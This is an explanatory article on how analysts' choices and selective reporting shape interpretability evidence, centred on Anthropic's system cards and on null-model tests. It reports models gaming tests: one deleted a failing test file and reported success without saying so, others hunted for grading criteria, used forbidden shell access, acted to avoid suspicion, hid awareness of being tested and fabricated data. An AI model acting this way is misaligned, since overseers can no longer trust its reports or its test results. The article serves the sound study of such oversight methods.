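# Researcher Degrees of Freedom and Selective Reporting in AI Developers' Interpretability Evidence

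## What interpretability evidence is and which choices produce it

Interpretability evidence is a claim about an AI model that rests on measuring or altering the model's internal activity, not only on reading its outputs. Testers who ask a chatbot a thousand trick questions and catch no lies have behavioural evidence. They would have interpretability evidence if they found a pattern of internal activity that accompanies lying and reported that it stayed near zero throughout the test. AI developers now cite such findings in the safety reports they publish with new models.

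Interpretability evidence is appealing because a model can behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the trigger. Simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity could still detect whether the trigger was on, scoring above 99% where guessing would score 50%.

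Results like that depend on which part of the model the researchers examined, which tool they used, and which texts they chose. Developers usually make those choices themselves in their own safety reports.

### Layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current chatbots, each layer has two parts. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, and a small network called an MLP transforms the information at each position. Both parts add their output to a running total, the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez and colleagues write this as

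$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention heads have written to it but before the MLP has. An activation is a list of this kind: the numbers that a model computes at one layer for one piece of text. In GPT-2 small, an old and tiny model that researchers still use for experiments, there are 12 layers and the list is 768 numbers long.

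*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that a single number inside a model can respond to several kinds of thing that look unrelated to a human, rather than standing for one concept. A popular explanation, still a hypothesis, is that models store far more concepts than they have numbers by giving each concept a direction that runs across many numbers. Most of the tools below look for such directions.

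### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Each item is a feature, and people usually label it with the concept it seems to respond to. The dictionary size is the number of features the SAE learns.

The encoding step turns an activation into feature strengths:

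$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{in}}h + b_{\mathrm{in}})$$

Here $h$ is the activation, a list of $d$ numbers. $W_{\mathrm{in}}$ is a learned grid of weights with one row per feature, and $b_{\mathrm{in}}$ is a learned list of offsets. In the basic version, the function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero. The result $z$ has one number per feature, and most of these should be zero.

The decoding step rebuilds the activation from the strengths:

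$$\hat{h} = W_{\mathrm{out}}z + b_{\mathrm{out}}$$

Each column of $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ is one feature's direction, $b_{\mathrm{out}}$ is another learned offset, and $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction. Each feature contributes its direction multiplied by its strength, so a feature with strength 0 contributes nothing.

Training adjusts the weights and offsets to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1\right]$$

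$\mathbb{E}$ means the average over activations from a large body of text. The term $\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert_2^2$ is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction, and $\lVert z\rVert_1$ is the sum of the feature strengths. The analyst picks the positive number $\lambda$, which sets the penalty per unit of feature strength.

Suppose an activation can be encoded with three features whose strengths add up to 6, leaving an error of 1, or with one feature of strength 4, leaving an error of 3. The loss is the error plus $\lambda$ times the total strength. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the loss is 4 with three features and 5 with one, so training favours three. At $\lambda = 1.5$, the losses are 10 and 9, so training favours one. Changing $\lambda$ therefore changes the account of which features the activation contains, even though the text and the model are the same.

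A penalty on the number of active features would be more direct, but a count changes in jumps, so the training procedure has no slope to follow. Penalising total strength works, but it pushes strengths below their proper values. Newer variants avoid some of this shrinkage. A Top-k SAE keeps the $k$ strongest features for each activation and zeroes the rest, while a JumpReLU SAE learns a separate cut-off for every feature.

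The formula has no term for honesty or deception. Researchers label each feature afterwards by collecting the texts on which it is strongest and writing a description, or having a language model write one. Many different dictionaries may also reconstruct the activations about equally well, so Barez and colleagues advise treating SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition rather than as the model's true parts.

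### Probes, steering, circuits and ablation

A probe is a simple classifier that an analyst trains to read a concept from activations. Unlike with an SAE, the analyst starts with the concept, then gathers labelled examples (such as true and false statements) and fits the classifier to the activations they produce. A good score shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but not that the model uses that information.

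Steering means adding or removing a direction in a model's activations to see how its behaviour changes. Researchers have found a direction that makes a model more or less likely to refuse requests. This is a kind of causal evidence that a probe cannot give, though other structures may also contribute to refusal.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections said to produce one behaviour. The standard example of such a behaviour is indirect object identification, in which a model given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, counts 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small that a circuit for this task could include, and the median circuit in his study has 200.

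Ablation means disabling or replacing a component to test whether a behaviour depends on it. The analyst might set the component's output to zero, or replace it with its average or a value from a different prompt. If the behaviour disappears, the component mattered, but if the behaviour survives, the component may be irrelevant or another part may be performing the same function.

### The choices, in the order an analyst meets them

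1. Model snapshot. Developers save many versions of a model during training and go on adjusting it afterwards. *Position* (2026), a call for more study of how training shapes models, makes the point that most circuit analysis covers a single model and often a single checkpoint, meaning one saved version. That version need not be the one customers use.
2. Layer. The analyst also has to pick a place within the layer: the residual stream, the attention output or the MLP output. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs at every layer of their smallest models but only at every fourth layer of their largest.
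3. Method. SAE, probe or circuit, and then which variant.
4. Dictionary size. Analysts usually state it as a multiple of the activation's length. Barez and colleagues list multiples from 2 to 16 for different layers of the residual stream; Heap and colleagues mostly used 64. In a bigger dictionary, one feature for "bank" may split into separate features for river banks and investment banks.
5. Sparsity. This is $\lambda$ in the formula above, or $k$ in a Top-k SAE, where reported values commonly run from 32 to 150.
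6. Random seed. Training starts from random numbers, and a new start can yield a substantially different dictionary.
7. Threshold. The activation threshold is the level above which a feature or probe counts as active. An analyst can set one even where the SAE already has its own cut-off.
8. Prompts. Someone has to decide which texts the model reads. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), existing workflows can merge several mechanisms into a single circuit when the prompt set mixes examples that the model processes differently.
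9. Metric. For a circuit, this could be the gap between the scores of the right and wrong answers, or the shift in the model's whole range of predictions.
10. Examples shown. SAEs often have tens of thousands of features, and a report has room for a few. Heap and colleagues scored 100 drawn at random from each SAE. An analyst can also show the ten that look clearest.

Few of these choices have a single right answer, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly. A specification is one complete set of choices, from layer to metric. Mahale writes it as a tuple, $s = (o, a, d, m, \tau, P, r, g)$, whose elements are, in order, the rule for finding the circuit, the type of ablation, the altered prompts that supply replacement values, the metric, the size threshold, the prompt variant, the seed, and the level of detail in the final claim. He took every option from published implementations.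 Combining the options for the first seven elements gave 18,480 planned specifications for one small model and one behaviour, none of which included an SAE.

### One feature on ten texts

An invented example shows the effect a single choice can have. An analyst has an SAE feature labelled "deception" and ten texts from a model, five written before a round of safety training and five after. Each text has many tokens, so she summarizes each text by the feature's highest strength, though she could have used the average. The earlier texts score 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 1.3 and 2.1, and the later ones score 0, 0, 0.4, 3.8 and 6.5.

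| Counts as active if above | All ten texts | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 1 | 40% | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 3 | 20% | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 5 | 10% | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

As the threshold rises, the share of active texts falls from 80% to 10%, and the comparison changes direction. Training halved the deception count at a threshold of 0.5, left it unchanged at 1, and raised it from zero at 3. Every row is calculated correctly from the same ten numbers, and an analyst could defend a low threshold (it misses less) or a high one (weak activations are often noise). A reader who sees only one row cannot tell that the others exist.

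### Researcher degrees of freedom and selective reporting

Researcher degrees of freedom are the defensible choices an analyst can make that change the result. The term comes from *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011), which reviewed roughly 30 articles to see how researchers discarded reaction times that were "too fast". It found cut-offs at 100, 150, 200 and 300 milliseconds, among others, none of which was necessarily wrong.

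Simmons and colleagues tested how much such freedom matters by simulating experiments on pure noise, with 15,000 samples per scenario. A conventional test should produce a false positive in 5% of them. The rate rose to 9.5% when the analyst could choose between two outcome measures or their average, and to 7.7% when the analyst could add ten observations per group if the first test found no effect. It was 11.7% when the analyst could choose whether and how to control for gender, and 12.6% when the analyst could drop one of three experimental conditions. An analyst with all four options found an effect in 60.7% of the samples.

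They also ran an experiment in which listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles seemed to make students nearly a year and a half younger, a statistically significant result (p = .040). The data were real and the statistics were correct, but the short write-up left out a third song, many other questions the students answered, and the team's checks of the results after about every ten participants. It also reported only the analysis that adjusted for the age of each student's father. Without that adjustment, the effect was not significant (p = .33).

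That write-up is a case of selective reporting, which means publishing some of the analyses that were run and leaving out others because of what they showed. Fabrication, by contrast, means inventing or altering data. Simmons and colleagues attribute selective reporting to ambiguity about the best decision and the wish for a result, rather than to malice. They add that their remedy, a set of disclosure rules, will not stop the rare person who sets out to deceive.

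A result can have the same problem even when the analyst reports every test they ran. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) distinguishes two procedures that people tend to confuse. In "fishing", a researcher runs many tests on the data $y$ and reports the best, $T(y;\phi_{\mathrm{best}}(y))$, where $T$ is the test and $\phi$ stands for the analytic choices. In the other, which Gelman and Loken think is far more common, the researcher runs only one test, $T(y;\phi(y))$, but would have run a different one if the data had looked different. The single result still carries much of the same bias, because with other data the researcher would have made other reasonable choices and reached another positive finding.

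Researcher degrees of freedom can affect an interpretability result even when the analyst runs only one analysis and hides nothing. For example, an analyst might examine layer 20, find a feature that responds clearly to lies, and report it. If the results at layer 20 had been unclear, she would have tried layer 24 or a larger dictionary, and each step would have seemed sensible. A record showing that she chose layer 20 before looking at the results would help.

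The psychologists' numbers do not transfer to interpretability. The 60.7% comes from significance tests on small samples of noise, and interpretability claims often come with no such test. Gelman and Loken say that the problem would not be huge given large real differences, large samples and precise measurement. A developer can address chance by running a model on as many prompts as it can pay for, but even with ten million texts instead of ten, the analyst would still have to choose which row of the table to use as the threshold.

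## What developers' safety reports disclose about these choices

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and safety findings. In April 2026 Anthropic published one for Claude Mythos Preview, a model offered only to selected partners. Section 4.5 of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers the model's internal activity in 32 pages. For each choice an analyst has to make, a reviewer can check whether Anthropic gives the setting, explains it, or reports results under a different one. The findings apply to only one company, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind may disclose more or less.

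### The SAE and its features

Anthropic trained an SAE on activations from one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. In Section 4.5, it gives no reason for choosing that depth and reports no SAE results from other layers. The section also omits the dictionary size, the sparsity setting, the type of SAE, the random seed and the reconstruction error.

The missing dictionary size matters to one of Anthropic's findings. In a training task, Mythos Preview had to make five failing tests pass without modifying the test files. Its fix broke another test, and it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. A tool that describes activations in words produced descriptions mentioning a grader on about 10% of the tokens, yet the researchers found no SAE feature for awareness of a grader. Anthropic trusts the verbal descriptions and suspects that the SAE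 may have been too small to learn such a feature. This may well be right, but readers who don't know the dictionary size cannot judge the explanation, or tell what else the SAE might have missed when no worrying feature was active.

Anthropic discloses its choice of model version more clearly. It trained the SAE on one snapshot from post-training, the later stage that turns a general text predictor into an assistant, and ran its analyses on various early versions. It warns that the behaviour shown may not represent the final model. It says it used an earlier version to study destructive actions because the problem was more pronounced there.

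To pick features, Anthropic started from a list of concepts fixed in advance, including deception, reward hacking (scoring well on a task by cheating), evaluation awareness and distress. An automated pipeline wrote contrastive pairs (matched texts that differ in whether the concept is present), and the researchers identified each concept's corresponding features. They then added "notable features" they had found while investigating individual transcripts.

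Adding features later makes sense in a monitoring system, which is meant to catch problems. The added features are weaker evidence, though, because the analysts chose them after seeing how the features behaved, which is the data-dependent choice that Gelman and Loken warned about. Section 4.5 does not give the full list of concepts or mark which features came from the list and which were added later.

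### From flagged transcripts to three examples

Anthropic used the features to search for trouble during training:

1. It periodically sampled transcripts from post-training.
2. It recorded each feature's highest activation anywhere in the transcript.
3. It flagged a transcript if that maximum fell in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set, a reference collection that shows how high the feature usually goes.
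4. A pipeline built on Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups where the feature had fired for a dull reason, such as a fictional character telling a lie.
5. The pipeline filtered the remaining groups for notable or concerning behaviour, and researchers read the most concerning ones.

The card does not give the number of transcripts at step 1 or the number left after each later step. It also does not describe the calibration set. A percentile cut-off places the same share of that set above it regardless of what the texts contain.

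Anthropic then shows three episodes "out of many more". In one, a "strategic manipulation" feature activated while the model searched the file system for the grading criteria. In another, features for snooping and bypassing security activated as it found a forbidden route to a command line. In the third, a "guilt and shame" feature activated when the model emptied some files because a bug had left it without the tool to delete them.

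These episodes support Anthropic's point in that passage, that the monitoring can find problems worth reading about. In the card's summary, Anthropic goes further, claiming that the model "often" recognizes that its actions are transgressive while taking them. To judge "often", it would help to know how many bad actions the researchers examined and how many of those showed no such feature. The researchers also reviewed some transcripts because a feature had flagged them, so finding that feature active there is unsurprising.

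A before-and-after comparison is more persuasive, although it comes from a single transcript. An early version of the model had instructions not to read certain database records, but its overly broad search accidentally brought up the answer. No concerning features were active when it wrote the search. Features linked to cheating and privileged information activated once the answer appeared, and others linked to avoiding suspicion activated as the model widened its stated margin of error to look less exact. This change makes it harder to dismiss the later activations as coming from mislabeled features that are always active.

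### Where the 29% comes from

The card's best-known interpretability figure concerns evaluation awareness, meaning signs that a model thinks it may be being tested, which could make good test results misleading. Anthropic reports evidence that, in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural test suite, Mythos Preview privately considers whether it is being tested.

The figure comes from an activation verbalizer, not the SAE. The verbalizer is a version of the model that Anthropic trained to take the activation at one token and describe its content in words. Anthropic warns that the tool can make up details, and it had not yet published the training procedure. The transcripts came from automated audits, in which another AI model plays out invented scenarios with the model under test.

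Anthropic first removed transcripts in which the scenario itself mentioned evaluation or monitoring. It then applied the verbalizer to the colon after the word "Assistant" at the start of each turn, because the model often stores information about its upcoming reply there. Finally, it graded the verbalizer's descriptions for signs that the model took the scenario for a test.

The result depends on what one counts:

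- By turn, 7.6% showed evaluation awareness, in most cases without any mention of it in the model's text. Another 9.4% were ambiguous and 83.0% showed no sign.
- By conversation branch, meaning a stretch that the tested model sees as one separate conversation, 71.3% showed no unverbalized awareness.
- By full investigation, which can contain several branches, a majority showed some. Anthropic thinks that "debrief" conversations late in some investigations may account for part of this.

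Anthropic does not explain how it reached 29%, but the figure almost certainly comes from the share of branches that showed unverbalized awareness, which is 28.7%. A branch counts if any of its turns does, so a ten-turn branch with one suspicious turn scores 10% when measured by turn and 100% when measured by branch. Including ambiguous turns would raise the share of turns from 7.6% to 17.0%. None of these figures is wrong, and Anthropic deserves credit for reporting all three units, but the summary gives only the 29% and describes it as a share of "transcripts" rather than branches.

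Anthropic concludes that the rate is low enough, taken with its other evidence, for the company to have a "reasonably comprehensive understanding" of the model's behaviour in unusual situations. Anthropic does not say in the card what rate would have been too high. There is also no earlier figure for comparison, because Anthropic had not applied the method to previous models.

Anthropic reports two checks on the verbalizer's reliability. It ran the verbalizer on 465 transcripts of real coding work inside the company and found signs of test awareness in seven of about 2,700 turns, or roughly 0.3%, so the tool does not describe everything as a test. However, the coding sessions differ from the audits in subject as well as in being real, and Anthropic notes that false alarms could be more common in higher-stakes settings. Anthropic also built a separate probe for evaluation awareness, which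 it found to be noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer's results. Both methods flagged all four examples in the card, so the examples do not show where the methods disagree.

The discarded transcripts could have supplied a positive control, a case where researchers already know the property is present. If a scenario tells the model it is in a test, the verbalizer should detect that. Section 4.5 does not report how often it did.

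### Suppressing evaluation awareness

To see whether this awareness changes behaviour, Anthropic also tried to turn it down by steering. The researchers wrote pairs of prompts, recorded the activations at every layer, and subtracted one set from the other. In outline, the vector for layer $\ell$ and the altered activation are

$$v_\ell = c\,(h_\ell^{+} - h_\ell^{-}), \qquad h'_\ell = h_\ell - 0.1\,v_\ell$$

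where $h_\ell^{+}$ comes from prompts that show the concept, $h_\ell^{-}$ comes from matched prompts that do not, and $c$ is a single scaling factor for all layers. There were three contrasts: an agent that recognizes a test against one that does not, monitored outputs against unmonitored ones, and an agent that behaves differently when observed against one that does not. For comparison, Anthropic steered with several vectors built from irrelevant pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

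This is the best-documented experiment in the section. Anthropic says it chose a steering strength of 0.1 because that was roughly the most it could apply without making the model's output strange. It reports results for all three contrasts and for the irrelevant vectors. Misaligned behaviour rose, mostly through cooperation with users who wanted help with something harmful. Deception rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. The steered model's misalignment rate was still lower than those of the unsteered previous models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

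Anthropic reports that steering reduced *verbalized* awareness, which the model states in its text, but does not report what the activation verbalizer found afterwards. Most of the awareness Anthropic had measured was unverbalized. If much of that remained after steering, the experiment understates how much good behaviour depends on suspecting a test. Anthropic also ran the experiment on an early version of the model with slightly different scenarios.

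Elsewhere in the section, Anthropic tested "a large panel" of steering vectors for their effect on destructive actions and reported three groups with reliable effects. Steering toward calm, positive emotions made destructive actions more likely, while steering toward frustration or a perfectionist persona made them less likely. These results would have been hard to predict. The card does not give the size of the panel, and testing enough vectors will produce some effects by chance. The same pattern also appeared in transcripts without steering, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

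The results also depended on steering strength. Amplifying a feature for "unsafe and risky code" stopped the model from searching for credentials by making it refuse the task. Anthropic says, without showing the results, that in other settings moderate amplification made bad behaviour more common and strong amplification made it less common. An analyst who tested only one strength could have reported either effect, depending on the strength chosen.

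### Which choices the card discloses

| Choice | What section 4.5 contains | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Various early versions; a reason for the study of destructive actions | Stated, partly justified |
| SAE layer | One layer, about two-thirds of the way through | Stated |
| SAE type, dictionary size, sparsity, seed | Nothing | Silent |
| Features to monitor | Contrastive pairs, plus later additions; partial list of concepts | Partly stated |
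| Transcripts sampled for monitoring | "Periodically", from post-training; no number | Partly stated |
| Flag threshold | 99th percentile | Stated |
| Calibration set | Mentioned but not described | Silent |
| Monitoring examples shown | Three "out of many more"; no selection rule | Partly stated |
| Token the verbalizer reads | Colon after "Assistant", with a reason | Justified |
| Unit for counting awareness | Turns, branches and full investigations | Alternatives reported |
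| Method for detecting awareness | Verbalizer and probe, which agree weakly; a rate only for the verbalizer | Alternatives partly reported |
| Vectors for suppressing awareness | Three contrasts and irrelevant controls | Alternatives reported |
| Strength for suppressing awareness | 0.1, the most that kept output normal | Justified |

The report discloses least about the sparse autoencoder (SAE), whose features supply many of the section's most vivid examples. An outside researcher could repeat the broad steps of the awareness experiment on another model but could not rebuild the monitoring system.

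### What changed in later cards

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview. *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* (2026), a blog commentary on the new card, reports that Anthropic kept the feature pipeline, the 99th-percentile flag and the three steering contrasts. The commentary objects that the card treats the pipeline as routine without arguing that it should be. The objection is fair, but reusing an earlier experiment also leaves analysts less room to pick settings that make the new model look good.

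In this case, the repeat produced a result unfavorable to Anthropic. Suppressing evaluation awareness raised deception and important omissions slightly more than it had in previous models. The steered transcripts included fabricated data, as well as software flaws that the model had planted after failing to find real ones. Anthropic called the effect modest overall but the results moderately concerning, since some of the model's apparent honesty might depend on "evaluation-like circumstances".

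Readers can easily confuse these methods, as the same commentary shows. It attributes the suppression experiment to the SAE, although the vectors came from contrasting prompts. It also claims that the 29% figure was enough to keep Mythos Preview from general release, whereas Anthropic attributes that decision largely to the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws.

By June, Anthropic had changed its measurements. Its summary of the Mythos 5 card reports significant rates of awareness of evaluation and grading, which the model does not always verbalize, and introduces "new and more detailed measurements". Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, cites the card for hidden awareness of grading in about 24% of training episodes, with 6% actively exploitative. Those percentages cover coding environments with a high risk of gaming the grader, not training as a whole.

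The November card covers Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means that the internal evidence connects the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it makes. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong writer cheema (2026) reports the share of transcripts that scored 6 or higher: 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

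April's 29% and November's 43% aren't directly comparable because the tool, the unit and the definition all differ. The November definition is also stricter, since a transcript in which the model clearly recognizes a test but doesn't act on it scores at most 5. The remaining 57% may therefore include many transcripts that show awareness, which is part of why cheema finds the prevalence of awareness unclear. Anthropic could connect the two series by running both methods on one model.

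The other, more serious complaint from cheema is that the 5.2 card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. A score of 6 means that a judge saw a link between awareness and a choice, but the choice could have been better or worse than the one the model would otherwise have made. The April experiments used interventions to test which. If cheema is right, Anthropic stopped reporting an estimate of the effect just as its measure of awareness reached its highest value.

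### How much weight the findings bear

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out the wider safety argument as eight claims. The third is that severe misalignment across all settings, unnoticed by Anthropic, is very unlikely. Four claims support it, and one of these relies on the alignment assessment, which includes interpretability findings, behavioural audits, training reviews and outside tests. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

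So the interpretability findings are a modest part of the case for low risk. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) notes that Anthropic considers this supporting claim weaker for Mythos 5.2 because the model is more capable, but regards the overall conclusion as "overdetermined", meaning that other evidence is enough to support it. He tentatively agrees that the risk is low. But he worries that Anthropic presents each model's risk as a change from the last model's, so small changes could add up until no one should still believe the argument.

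In 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, citing incidents in which its models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. This evidence came from the models' behaviour rather than from their activations. Similarly, Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview's most concerning behaviours came to light only through monitored use, after the 24-hour review it ran before wider internal use. That review included audits with evaluation awareness suppressed.

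Selective reporting usually favours the analyst, but much of what Anthropic published does not favour Anthropic. The cards report a probe that barely agreed with the main tool, more misbehaviour when researchers suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, and hidden reasoning about how to get past a grader. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the 5.2 models voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic said this made their real-world behaviour harder to predict. These disclosures make wholesale suppression of unflattering results less likely, but they cannot show whether Anthropic ran other analyses and dropped them.

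Anthropic has tried one direct check for selective reporting. For Opus 4.7, it gave Mythos Preview a near-final draft of the alignment section, along with relevant internal Slack discussions, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything important. *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* quotes the review, which Anthropic printed in full. Mythos Preview called the section a fair summary but noted that some of the opening bullet points were milder than the detailed findings beneath them, and that the team had worked under time pressure with open questions about the evaluation-awareness results. Comparing a draft with the internal record is the right kind of test, but the reviewer was Anthropic's own model, and Anthropic controlled what it could read.

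## The case that undisclosed choices disqualify the evidence

Some researchers would give findings like Anthropic's little weight as they stand. They argue that common interpretability tools return convincing explanations even when there is nothing to explain, so a convincing explanation proves little until the analyst has ruled out that possibility. They do not accuse developers of hiding bad results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which sets out this view at length, calls for interpretability claims to include a margin of uncertainty, a comparison with systems known to lack the claimed mechanism, and a check on whether other explanations fit equally well. It argues that readers should distrust a feature or circuit reported without a margin of uncertainty, just as they would distrust a clinical trial that reported an effect without a confidence interval.

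### Two brain studies

The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in the fish's brain whose activity seemed to follow the photographs. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small cubes, called voxels, and the analysis ran a separate test on each. If an analyst tests 10,000 voxels with a cut-off that noise passes once in 1,000 tries, about ten voxels will look active even in a brain with no activity. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of tests, no active regions remained.

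Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Go Figure* that the study's message was to make the adjustment, though many people remember it as proof that brain scanning is unreliable. They blame the misreading partly on the only figure, which showed the result before the adjustment. Only the text reported that nothing remained afterwards. Because the original data are lost, they scanned another dead fish and got the same pattern.

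The second study, from 2020, gave about 70 teams the same set of brain scans and asked each for yes-or-no answers to nine hypotheses. The teams disagreed widely on most of them. Taylor and colleagues think critics again draw the wrong lesson when they cite this as evidence that the analyst's choices can decide the answer. Each team first produced a map of how strongly each part of the brain responded, then applied a cut-off. Before the cut-off, most of the maps had similar patterns and differed mainly in strength. The cut-off turned those differences into conflicting answers. Removing one participant from a group of 47 or slightly fewer could also change the number of regions above the cut-off by as much as a quarter.

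Taylor and colleagues have a stake in this reading because they are campaigning for researchers to publish the fainter regions too, but the 2020 study itself reported the agreement between the maps. Fuller disclosure removed much of the apparent conflict, but not all of it. A few teams' maps were different throughout, and a reviewer deciding whether to approve a model's release still needs a yes or a no.

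### Four ways an explanation can fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a simplified stand-in for the model, which should give the same answers as the model to a chosen set of questions. Its average error is

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\left[D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\,S_e(q)\big)\right]$$

Here $e$ is the explanation and $\mathfrak{C}$ is the model together with the texts it reads. A question $q$ might be "what would the model output if we switched off this attention head?" The true answer is $q(\mathfrak{C})$, the explanation's answer is $S_e(q)$, and $D$ measures the gap between them. The symbol $\mu$ stands for the mix of questions the analyst cares about. With this in place, the paper separates four failures that people tend to lump together:

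- Estimation error: the analyst had limited data, and another seed, dataset or setting would have given a different explanation. Forgetting to adjust for many tests belongs here, so the salmon does too.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind has a large error. If the model stores something in a form other than a sum of directions, for example, a different SAE dictionary may not help.
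- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations tie for the smallest error.
- Mismatch between measurement and claim: the analyst takes a probe's good score, for example, as proof that the model uses the concept.

### Testing against random networks

The paper's dead salmon is a copy of BERT, an older language model, with random numbers in place of its trained weights. The experiment averaged the model's activations over each of 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews and tested whether they correlated with the review's sentiment, positive or negative. Some directions in the activations did correlate with sentiment at the conventional significance level, and a simple probe could predict sentiment to some extent.

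The experiment deliberately omitted the correction for multiple tests, and the paper expects the correlations to disappear with that correction. The probe result is harder to dismiss. The probe probably works because a random network still turns the same word into the same starting numbers, so "dreadful" and "delightful" produce different activations. It has found real information about the review, but the network did not learn that information.

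The proposed remedy is to put null models through the same analysis and count how often they do as well as the real one. With $B$ null models, the p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1+\#\{b : T_{\mathrm{null}}^{(b)} \ge T_{\mathrm{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

where $T_{\mathrm{obs}}$ is the score on the trained model, such as a probe's accuracy, and $T_{\mathrm{null}}^{(b)}$ is the score on null model number $b$. If 3 out of 100 null models match or beat the trained model, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty null models are enough to get below 0.05, provided that none of them matches it.

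*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tries this on three probing tasks, with 100 null models for each. For film-review sentiment, now with 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The third task used a small model, Pythia-160m, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The embeddings, the numbers the model assigns to each token before the first layer, explained about 45% of the variation. Random layers reduced that figure to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the final layers, the trained model did clearly better than the random ones.

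So the test separates what the layers add from what was already in the words, and some results pass it. A model that fails may still have the property being tested. The trained BERT's lead over the random copies, for example, grew in the later layers, and more sentences might have confirmed it. The analyst also chooses the null model. Randomizing the embeddings as well as the layers makes the test easier to pass in the place-name task than randomizing the layers alone. The paper recommends that analysts report which null model they used.

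It also argues that the test takes little compute, because several kinds of null model need at most one extra pass of text through the network. That is true for a probe, but an SAE analysis includes training the dictionary, so repeating it in full means training a new SAE for every null model.

Heap and colleagues did train SAEs on random networks. They used the Pythia family of open models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each:

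1. the trained model
2. the model as it was before training
3. a model with every weight redrawn at random, matched to the average and spread of the trained weights
4. the same, but with the trained embeddings kept
5. a control, in which the trained model received fresh noise in place of each token

A language model wrote a description of each sampled feature, then used it to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the feature. In the largest model, scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The score therefore distinguished structured input from noise, but not trained networks from random ones. The random networks did worse in the smallest models, and the gap narrowed as the models grew.

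Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the random and trained networks when they measured whether each feature responded to one token or to many. Features from random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those from the trained networks responded to more tokens in later layers. This helps explain the overlap, since a feature that responds to a single token is very easy to describe.

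The result weakens a high average score as evidence that an SAE has found what a model learned. Heap and colleagues do not claim that features from trained models are artefacts, and they call the scores useful but insufficient. They suggest that the SAEs may be accurately describing the little that a random network does, which is to preserve patterns already in the text. Their largest model is far smaller than the models in developers' system cards. A feature that activates on many kinds of lie with no words in common would be much harder to get from a random network.

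### Several explanations for one behaviour

A network can pass the null test and still leave the analyst with too many explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to search the possible explanations systematically. One network had two inner layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, outputting 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1. It could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or by checking separately for "only the first" and "only the second" and accepting either. Both methods give the same answers through different intermediate steps, which a mechanistic explanation is supposed to identify.

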